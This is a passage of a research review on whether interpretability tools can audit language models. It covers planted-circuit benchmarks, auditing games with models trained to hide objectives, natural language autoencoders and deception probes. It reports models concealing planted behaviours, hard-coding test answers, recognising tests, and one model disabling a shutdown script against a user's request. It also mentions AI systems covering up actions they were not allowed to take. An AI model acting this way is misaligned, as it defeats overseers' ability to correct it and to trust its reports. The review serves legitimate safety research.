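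A 2025 competition used the same tracks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries did particularly well at finding circuits when they combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects. The judges ranked circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve, so these approaches improved faithfulness but may or may not have brought the circuits closer to the real mechanism.

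### Is the planted circuit the only correct one?

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They called a circuit better if it matched the full model's answer on more held-out prompts when activations from other prompts replaced the missing connections. On ten InterpBench tasks, they made rival circuits by swapping some of the planted circuit's connections for others.

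When measured with ordinary swaps, faithfulness rarely ranked the planted circuit and a rival in the wrong order. With zeros, in one model that exchanges neighbouring numbers, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of these comparisons, and that circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average than the better one. Among circuits found by discovery methods, faithfulness measured with ordinary swaps ranked 18.0% of pairs incorrectly on four tasks in pretrained language models, compared with 8.7% on InterpBench.

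Geng and colleagues blame the ablation, because it feeds the circuit inputs that it would never receive in the intact model. For 96 of 100 misjudged pairs, they found a way to restore some of the original signals so that the better circuit ranked higher on faithfulness. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so chance may have contributed to this result, although each success also had to work on new prompts.

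Their results also cast doubt on whether the planted circuits are the right standard for scoring methods. On all ten tasks, circuits found by EAP-IG agreed with the full model at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit of the same size. In a model that returns the last item of a list, agreement was 99.8% for the EAP-IG circuits and 97.3% for the planted circuit. A method can therefore score lower on InterpBench for finding a circuit that reproduces the model better than the planted one does.

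One explanation is that several circuits are equally good. Another is that the official list of connections is incomplete, so some of the "false" connections that methods report may be real. Strict training constrains whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but the listed connections between them come from the program. Geng and colleagues found that running only the listed connections can lose contributions that the model needs, so they kept every outgoing connection of each planted component.

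The circuit planted in an InterpBench model explains the model better than a rival that only gives the right answers, because its components also behave like the program's variables when researchers swap their activations between inputs. Passing this test doesn't make the circuit unique, since Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms that both passed every such swap in one network. The same search on InterpBench models would show how many algorithms fit them. Without that search, an InterpBench score measures agreement with the mechanism the researchers trained in, which may not be the only one that fits.

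Tan and colleagues know of no established way to find a provably correct or unique circuit in a model whose mechanisms were not deliberately built in.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

Gupta and colleagues describe their suite as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that can't find an accurate circuit here won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The argument is mostly sound, because each model in the suite does only one task and the largest held-out case has 128 components and 1,520 connections, compared with roughly 30,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Failure on the suite therefore counts against a method unless there is a good explanation for it.

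A method may fail to recover a planted mechanism because of how the mechanism was planted. The gradients in InterpBench models turned out to be very small, possibly because the researchers had trained the models until every activation swap produced the right output. That would handicap edge attribution patching (EAP), which relies on gradients, for a reason that has nothing to do with ordinary models. An auditor should rule out this kind of cause before rejecting a method.

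A method's success on these models is weaker evidence than its failure. The models derived from RASP programs lack the normalisation layers of ordinary transformers, and none of the suite's models has to use the same components for thousands of tasks. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because the models have too few features for a meaningful test. Methods have done worse on real models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that no combination of method and metric recovers the whole known circuit for the Mary and John sentences.

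Strict training also removes backup components like GPT-2's, which auditors need to find. InterpBench penalises components outside the circuit for affecting the output, and the newer models were trained with a version of this penalty that swaps many of those components at once to discourage backups. A method that overlooks backups could therefore get a perfect score.

An auditor can avoid this problem by planting the kind of mechanism being audited. To support the claim that a model refuses harmful requests because of their meaning, the auditor could write a program with two routes to refusal, one triggered by listed words and one by meaning, train a small transformer to implement it, and check whether the method finds both. A method that finds only the second route would lead to the same mistake made by the auditor who relied on the meaning circuit.

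## How well do interpretability tools find hidden behaviours in language models?

When researchers plant a mechanism in a model, they know what every component does, but so far they have done this only in models far smaller than the ones auditors examine. In a large language model it is easier to plant a behaviour, by training the model to do something odd and not reveal it. Investigators who don't know what the behaviour is then look for it with a fixed set of tools, in what researchers call an auditing game. Because the researchers don't know how the model produces the behaviour, the game can show whether a tool helps an investigator find it, but not whether the tool's account of the mechanism is right.

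Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. (A reward model scores a language model's answers during training.) They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. Three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. But a team that has learned the answer can't play again, so later games mostly use AI agents as investigators.

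### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- with transcripts, by training on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones;
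- with documents, by training on 40,000 invented reports of evaluations in which the model showed the behaviour.

The resulting models often revealed the planted behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used either supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on rewritten answers that don't reveal the behaviour, or KTO, which also penalises the original answers that did. They combined the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of preventing a model from revealing it, which gave four models per behaviour and 56 in total.

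The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of target and tool got 16 runs.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
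| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target continues a reply whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | The agent writes its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Summaries and transcripts from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honesty to the target's activations | 22.3% |

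"Scaffolded" means another model writes a varied set of inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. The three best tools are all black-box, so they need no access to the target's internals.

The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, helped on only some targets. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents to plant a hidden behaviour and then given supervised fine-tuning. Average success stayed at about 34% on the corresponding models trained on transcripts, and fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the KTO models.

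Without scaffolding, the black-box tools did no better than chat, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of black-box versus white-box access. Three of the white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, also read activations from 50 generic prompts. Those prompts may never trigger a behaviour that appears only with Anthropic researchers, which may be why no white-box tool helped the agent find it. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one target, because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

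Sparse autoencoders helped an agent find one model's hidden scepticism of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. When it also had sparse autoencoder features about AI governance to follow up, it found it in 8. With scaffolded text completion, it found it in 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces good evidence but the agent still fails to identify the hidden behaviour. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Honesty steering made target models report faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead. One target model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The scores therefore depend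 on the agent as well as the tool, and a more capable agent might do better with the same tool.

The scoring is also generous, because it counts one right guess out of ten as a success. An auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which was true. Every target has a planted behaviour, and the agent knows it is looking for one, so the success rates don't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

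### Natural language autoencoders

The text descriptions that helped explain Opus 4.6's Russian reply come from a natural language autoencoder, which AuditBench did not test. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation h in words, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation as ĥ from the description alone. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the distance between them small.

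Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

A high score doesn't require true descriptions. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 10 for a history text and −10 for a recipe, and the second is 1 for a formal text and −1 for an informal one. If all four combinations are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0) and the squared distance from it is always 101. Suppose the reconstructor uses the word for the topic but ignores the word for the tone. It rebuilds the activation for a formal history text, (10, 1), as (10, 0). The squared error is 1, so the score is 1 − 1/101, or 99%. The verbaliser could get the tone wrong every time without lowering the score. The two models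 could also come to use "formal" for informal texts and "informal" for formal ones. The score would then be 100%, even though every statement about tone would be false.

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

Both failures in the example have appeared in experiments. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a publicly released autoencoder by replacing one claim at a time in its descriptions with a false one. The descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, since the test isn't very sensitive. In a related control, it recovered a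 topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on template stories whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the autoencoders developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction relied on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored this wording.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the descriptions produced by Anthropic's autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against a code in which one concept stands for another, because if "formal" stood for something else, its French translation could still be decoded the same way.

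*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a released autoencoder's own reconstructor could identify the right account of an activation. The reconstructor selected the right account over accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed by one false claim, it selected the right account only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance. The "right" accounts were the autoencoder's own descriptions, and the false claims concerned only the content of the conversation, which an auditor can check by reading it.

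Training a natural language autoencoder for longer doesn't reliably make its descriptions more informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), every test score rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book was written. Rewarding true claims for the last 50 steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague.

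### Checks by other methods

Reconstructing an activation from a description doesn't show that the description is accurate, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by changing the model's activations. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". They edited the description to use "mouse" instead, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

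In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. Editing the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and changing the model's activation accordingly, made odd answers more common. A random change to the activation had less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change to the activation may act like a new line in the prompt. They think the experiment shows that the activation affects the answer but leaves open whether it is a belief.

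The same disagreement arises over whether models know they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 words from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description for any of those words referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only responded to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern.

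### The auditing game again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the autoencoder to an agent investigating a version of the 2025 hidden-objective model. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

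In this game, the autoencoder found the idea that connected the model's habits. Sparse autoencoders had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the connecting idea. At these win rates, ten runs would have a 72% to 80% chance of including at least one win, although an auditor would still have to recognise which report was right.

The agents had some help that a real auditor would lack. The researchers placed the autoencoder just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders placed two thirds of the way through, as in Anthropic's other tests, produced no results that mentioned reward models. The new tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents did well without it, because a search for "reward model" returned the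 invented study.

A win shows that the descriptions were useful, but descriptions can be useful without being faithful. One that mentions "known reward model biases" at the wrong word, or for the wrong reason, may still lead the agent to the right answer.

### Did the planted behaviours take hold?

An agent can't fairly lose the game if the target hardly shows the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models in November 2026 against two criteria that they had registered in advance:

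- on prompts meant to trigger it, the model shows the behaviour more than 50% of the time;
- the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for (model's rate − ordinary Qwen3-14B's rate) is above 20 percentage points.

A model that flattered users on 70% of prompts would meet the first criterion but would fail the second if ordinary Qwen3-14B flattered users on 60%.

Only seven of the 13 models passed, including those that oppose AI regulation, invent citations and hard-code test answers. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, defer to them, promote themselves and favour Russia.

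These were smaller models based on Qwen3-14B, all trained with KTO and with behaviours planted using transcripts, whereas AuditBench's published success rates come from the Llama versions. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every Llama target showed its behaviour more often than the untrained model, but that condition is much easier to meet. Blatant behaviours are also more likely to meet the criteria. A model that slants 30% of its policy advice towards Russia would fail them, though an auditor would want to know about it. Still, if some targets barely show their behaviour, AuditBench understates how well the tools work.

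Other features of planted behaviours make tools look better. Narrow training tends to leave a concept active where nothing in the prompt explains it. For instance, if a model has been trained to keep a secret word, an investigator can look at the start of its reply for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. Behaviour that arises in ordinary training may leave no such trace.

### Predicting the effect of a change

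In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues published *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which introduced a test based on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, with 30 responses to each, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour. Claude then edited the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways to find what caused it.

For example, parameter names misled Gemma 3 27B about a function called randomNum(max, min). The model gave the wrong range for the function's outputs in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters a and b.

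Each edit yields a claim that the edit will shift the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they excluded claims with shifts in between. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma. A predictor model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also query one interpretability tool up to five times, without changing the prompt or the model.

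The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
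| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools changed predictions, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". With the natural language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Among 479 true claims in one analysis, only three had a description that stated the cause outright.

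This result weakens the case for using these tools to explain why a model did something, but the test has limits. An auditor with access to the model could run the edit directly, whereas the researchers had to ban interventions because one would nearly reveal the answer. They tested only tools that read activations, so methods based on circuits might do better. The behaviours also had to be fairly common and have a cause that a clean edit could isolate.

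The predictor also starts with a hypothesis, whereas people often defend interpretability tools as a way to find one. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that defence too. They described Opus 4.6's switch into Russian to two earlier Claude models without mentioning the cause, which was mistranslated training data. One model included that cause in its first three guesses in 10 of 10 attempts, and the other did so in 6 of 10.

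### How many behaviours do the tools miss?

An absence claim depends on the detection rate. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an investigation finds nothing. If the investigation detects a share d of hidden behaviours and never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance is

0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]

Tools succeeded 51.3% of the time on average on AuditBench's document models with supervised fine-tuning. At that rate, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 5%. On transcript models with KTO, the average was 22.2%, which lowers the chance only to 8%. The underlying model, behaviours and tools are the same, so the difference comes from how the researchers planted and concealed the behaviours. The choice of tool matters too. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document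 models, which would lower the chance to 1.5%.

Nobody knows the detection rate for behaviours that arise naturally, because counting the ones a tool misses requires finding them some other way. Kane and colleagues show how this can work on a small scale. An earlier, very large search for unusual prompts had found that the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run. The search found no prompt that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained a small share of adjustable parameters on examples of each behaviour, expecting the model to learn a behaviour faster if it already had it. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of training all of them for the false claims about code, and none for the other two behaviours.

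Their method works only if the auditor already suspects a particular behaviour, and they didn't compare it with other tools in a realistic audit. A larger collection of behaviours found by search would let researchers estimate detection rates for natural behaviours, but only for the kinds a search can find.

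## Do audits need axioms, or only tools that have been shown to work?

A useless method can satisfy an axiom, and a tool can lead an investigator to a hidden behaviour even when it explains the model incorrectly. Some researchers want the field to define what an explanation must achieve before building more methods. Others would judge a method by whether it solves practical safety problems and leave definitions for later.

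### The case for definitions first

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers built explanation methods before agreeing what the methods were for, which makes it hard to tell whether a new one improves on an old one. They want researchers to say who will use an explanation and for what, state the properties that this use requires, and attach a rigorous test to each property. Faithfulness is usually one of these properties, but it isn't enough, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to help, such as "The model refused because of something in the prompt", which is true of most refusals.

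Researchers had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The small percentages are rough, because the researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with only 88% of them. If the model wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, it would have reported about 12% even if no paper contained such a definition.

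They also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, 24 of whom had used feature attribution, with 16 techniques between them. Ease of implementation or good documentation influenced 18 people's choice of method, and rigorous research influenced 10. Eight either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Still, 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful. Only three mentioned regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey is better evidence about debugging and data analysis than about audits.

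Deep learning worked long before anyone had a theory of it, which is an obvious objection to requiring axioms first. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see clear progress because predictions measurably improved, while explanation research has no such signal. Their argument therefore depends on the lack of a trustworthy measure of whether an explanation helps. If researchers had one, methods could come first here too, and the other camp proposes to supply such measures. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want researchers to test explanations on tasks such as debugging and auditing, so the two camps are closer than they first appear.

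### What behavioural tests can't settle

A second argument for stricter requirements concerns claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during testing can produce exactly the same results as a model that never had one. In that case the detection rate is zero, and an auditor who suspected a hidden objective with 10% probability before a clean audit should still put it at 10% afterward.

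Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence about bias, robustness and the presence of a capability. They think auditors also need evidence from inside the model to establish the absence of deception or hidden objectives. They cite a study of reasoning models in which the internal intention to refuse dropped sharply partway through the reasoning. An auditor who saw only the final answer would have missed the drop.

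Seth and Sankarapu's argument is strongest for a model that hides its behaviour perfectly. The target models in AuditBench didn't hide theirs perfectly, and a test that catches some hidden behaviours still provides some evidence. Tests of a model's internals can fail in the same way, since a model with a hidden objective might produce the same activations on every test as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself.

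The internal evidence they favour can also produce far more false alarms than correct detections when deception is rare. They report that linear probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic concealment scenarios, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would flag 95 to 99 of these along with about 10,000 honest ones. The probe could work well as a first filter, but somebody would still have to examine the flagged responses.

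Seth and Sankarapu define an "audit gap" as the difference between the access that a law's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent verifiers have. They rate 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments for it, but the ratings depend heavily on interpretation. Their table records a gap for the Council of Europe's AI convention, although the only access it lists is behavioural access, which verifiers already have. By their definition, there should be no gap. They appear to be rating how hard the convention's claims are to verify, which is a reasonable concern but different from a gap in access.

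The paper proposes that laws limit the weight given to behavioural evidence. It also proposes that developers who already give outside testers voluntary access let them use probes, swap activations and compare a model before and after training. None of these proposals is an axiom. The paper therefore supports looking inside the model, which an auditor could do with tools chosen entirely for their track record.

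### Why a regulator might want guarantees in advance

A regulator must write a rule before seeing the models it will cover, and usually before knowing which tools will exist. A formal property can apply to all of those models and tools. It also lets people challenge an audit, because one counterexample is enough to show that a method lacks the property.

Fixing requirements in advance also limits the freedom to shop for a method. Suppose 16 methods are available, and each has a 5% chance of making a dangerous model look safe. If their errors are independent, a developer who tries all 16 has a

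1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

chance of getting at least one reassuring result to show the regulator. Committing to one method beforehand brings the chance back to 5%. This doesn't take an axiom, since the rule could simply require the developer to register a method before the analysis. But a rule that names particular methods will date quickly, whereas one that names a property lets better methods qualify as they appear.

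The danger is that the regulator picks the wrong property. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give a common version of minimality for circuits. If F(C) measures how far circuit C's behaviour is from the model's, then

F(C without k) > F(C) for every component k in C

so removing any one component must make the circuit worse. In the earlier example of a model with two redundant pathways, a circuit containing both fails this condition, while a circuit containing only one can pass. A regulator who required it would therefore reject the complete circuit and accept one that leaves out the backup. The version that Wang and colleagues used avoids the problem by ablating other parts first, but the difference is easy to miss in a one-line requirement.

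### The case for tools that work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to its view partly through disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. The team judged them by how accurately a few active features could rebuild a model's activations. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now think relying on this measure slowed them down. An error of zero would have been ideal, but nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what an autoencoder with a slightly lower error could do that the previous one couldn't.

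The team learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, including a model's hidden goal. The team kept using them for that purpose but gave autoencoder research lower priority.

It now recommends working on a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a real safety goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When the auditors subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. No theorem guaranteed that this direction was the right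 one, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. Such a result needs a control with directions unrelated to testing, as in the later audit of Opus 4.6.

The team also recommends trying simple methods first. It investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after a user asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. These two steps explained the behaviour without access to the model's internals, and a sparse autoencoder would have added little.

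That approach depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters, which newer models do less often. Lindsey also attributes Anthropic's turn to practical work to the need to investigate real incidents. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was responding to when it acted, and the company has to explain the cause to the public. Because these events have already happened, investigators can compare a tool's account with the logs and rerun the model with one thing changed. Even an unreliable tool can therefore provide useful leads.

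Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the main risk of their approach is that researchers can optimise for the proxy and lose sight of the goal. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh similarly objects that a tool meant to monitor a model's thoughts by putting its activations into words can describe thoughts the model never had.

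Both teams mainly explain how researchers should spend their time. "Work on problems where you can measure success" is good advice for a laboratory, but an auditor needs to know how often a finished tool is right about models like the one being audited.

### How much does a track record prove?

AuditBench has 56 target models but only 14 planted behaviours. Suppose a tool finds all 14, and these are a random sample of the behaviours the auditor cares about. If the tool's true detection rate is d, the chance of a perfect score is d¹⁴, which falls to 5% when d is about 0.81. From a perfect score, the auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the tool finds more than about 81% of such behaviours.

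| Detection rate to establish with 95% confidence | Different behaviours the tool must find without a miss |
| --- | --- |
| 81% | 14 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

Running the tool again on the same 14 behaviours would show how consistently it finds them but wouldn't add much evidence about others. Researchers also chose the behaviours in the benchmark and trained them in, so they aren't a random sample, and an auditor is mostly worried about behaviours that arose by accident. Nanda, Engels and colleagues themselves don't count models with planted behaviours among the settings they trust by default. They think such models are artificial enough that an investigation may study quirks that won't generalise, although they consider the 2025 auditing game a good proxy task.

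An auditor who applies a benchmark score to a new model needs some reason to think that the new model resembles the benchmark models in the ways that affect the tool. None of the axioms for attributions or circuits provides one. The axioms can rule out methods without the work of building a benchmark, but an auditor can't use them to predict how often the remaining methods will find a behaviour that nobody planted. Neither camp has solved this problem, which is the hardest one for both.

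### What the proposed standards would make an auditor record

Several proposals fall between a mathematical axiom and a benchmark score. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should meet three scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated runs find the same mechanism and the finding survives changes to the inputs. It is predictive if it specifies what should happen under untested conditions.

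Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose an auditor finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. If the neuron responds to the profession, the model may be biased. If it responds to information that the person is a man, the masculine form is correct. When every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the auditor can't tell from the data which explanation is right. An auditor following these standards would write down a prediction for new sentences before running them. For instance, a neuron for the profession should respond to a female doctor but not to a male nurse.

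Lee and colleagues also grade four families of methods, and none passes all three standards. Probes pass on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, partly because their features depend on the training data. In one study they cite, a refusal feature that researchers found with chat data failed to generalise to web text. Concept bottleneck models pass only on falsifiability, and attention maps fail all three.

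They don't give a scoring rule for these grades, and they define falsifiability as a property of a claim, whatever method produced it. An auditor can make a vague claim with a probe, or a falsifiable one with an attention map by predicting which word the model's output depends on and then deleting that word to test the prediction. Grading each claim in an audit report would be more useful.

Lan and colleagues focus more on what happens after a claim is published. They describe two peer-reviewed studies of how small networks learn group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic. The studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Before then, someone who relied on either study would have had no warning that it was only partly right.

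Their remedy is a public platform where researchers could attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a claim for as long as people use it. The platform would also track what each claim depends on. For example, if somebody showed that the replacement network behind the finding about 491 was inaccurate at the relevant layer, the platform would mark the finding as doubtful and alert everyone following it. Over time, the community would turn the most useful checks into guidelines, such as running each method on random models and reporting the cases where it fails.

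Lan and colleagues argue that practical results are not enough. If someone says that an intervention "works" because it steers a model well, an auditor still needs a definition of steering well, and has to check after deployment whether the benchmark resembled real use. A tool's record therefore needs auditing too. Lan and colleagues don't want their guidelines to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct, and they advise against trusting their platform, which has no users yet, until people have tested and refined it.

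A separate position paper, *Position* (2026), asks researchers to disclose the assumptions behind any conclusion that one thing inside a model causes another. It applies this standard to ten well-known studies, including Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John sentences. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist serves a similar purpose for attributions.

| Proposal | What the auditor would record | What the record could still miss |
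| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | A test that could refute the claim, results from repeated runs and new inputs, and a prediction made in advance | A behaviour that none of the predictions concerns |
| Lan and colleagues | What each claim depends on, results on random models, failures and later criticism | A flaw that no reviewer has looked for |
| *Position* | The assumptions behind each causal claim | An assumption that is stated but false |
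| Sarpong and Commey | The assumptions behind an attribution, such as its value function | Two models with the same credits but different responses to small changes |
| Seth and Sankarapu | Results from probes, activation swaps and comparisons before and after training | A hidden objective that none of the probes can detect |
| Nanda, Engels and colleagues | The tool's score on a proxy task, compared with simpler methods | A difference between the proxy task and the real audit |

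All of these make an audit easier to check, but none sets a threshold for passing, so two auditors with identical records could disagree about whether to clear the model. Palumbo and colleagues' axioms come closer because they require an error rate for every step of a mechanism, but the auditor still has to decide what rate is acceptable. Under the four symmetries that Barbiero and colleagues propose, the verdict also depends on who will use the explanation.

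Lan and colleagues mention a possible template from medicine, the GRADE framework, which reviewers use to rate how certain the evidence for a treatment is. An audit could similarly attach a level of certainty to each finding. This would reflect the evidence more accurately than a single verdict on the whole model, though people would first have to agree on the levels.

### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing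 them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The current consolidated text of the Act shows which dates apply.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can correctly interpret the output. Seth and Sankarapu complain that the article sets no threshold for faithfulness and no method of checking it, so a provider could technically comply by supplying a saliency map. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, which are the usual subject of a safety audit. None of these articles mentions completeness, invariance, a maximum error or any other formal property of explanations.

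American credit law is more specific. Regulation B requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the main reasons on request, and its official commentary requires those reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. This resembles the dummy axiom, because a lender can't cite a factor that its model doesn't use. A lender that relies on conditional Shapley values to choose its reasons can violate the requirement, since these values may be nonzero for a feature the model never uses.

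The commentary, however, lets the lender choose the baseline. To select reasons, the lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. In a made-up case, an applicant has 20 points for income and 30 for payment history.

| Compared with | Average for income | Average for history | Shortfall, income | Shortfall, history |
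| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 35 | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 25 | 42 | 5 | 12 |

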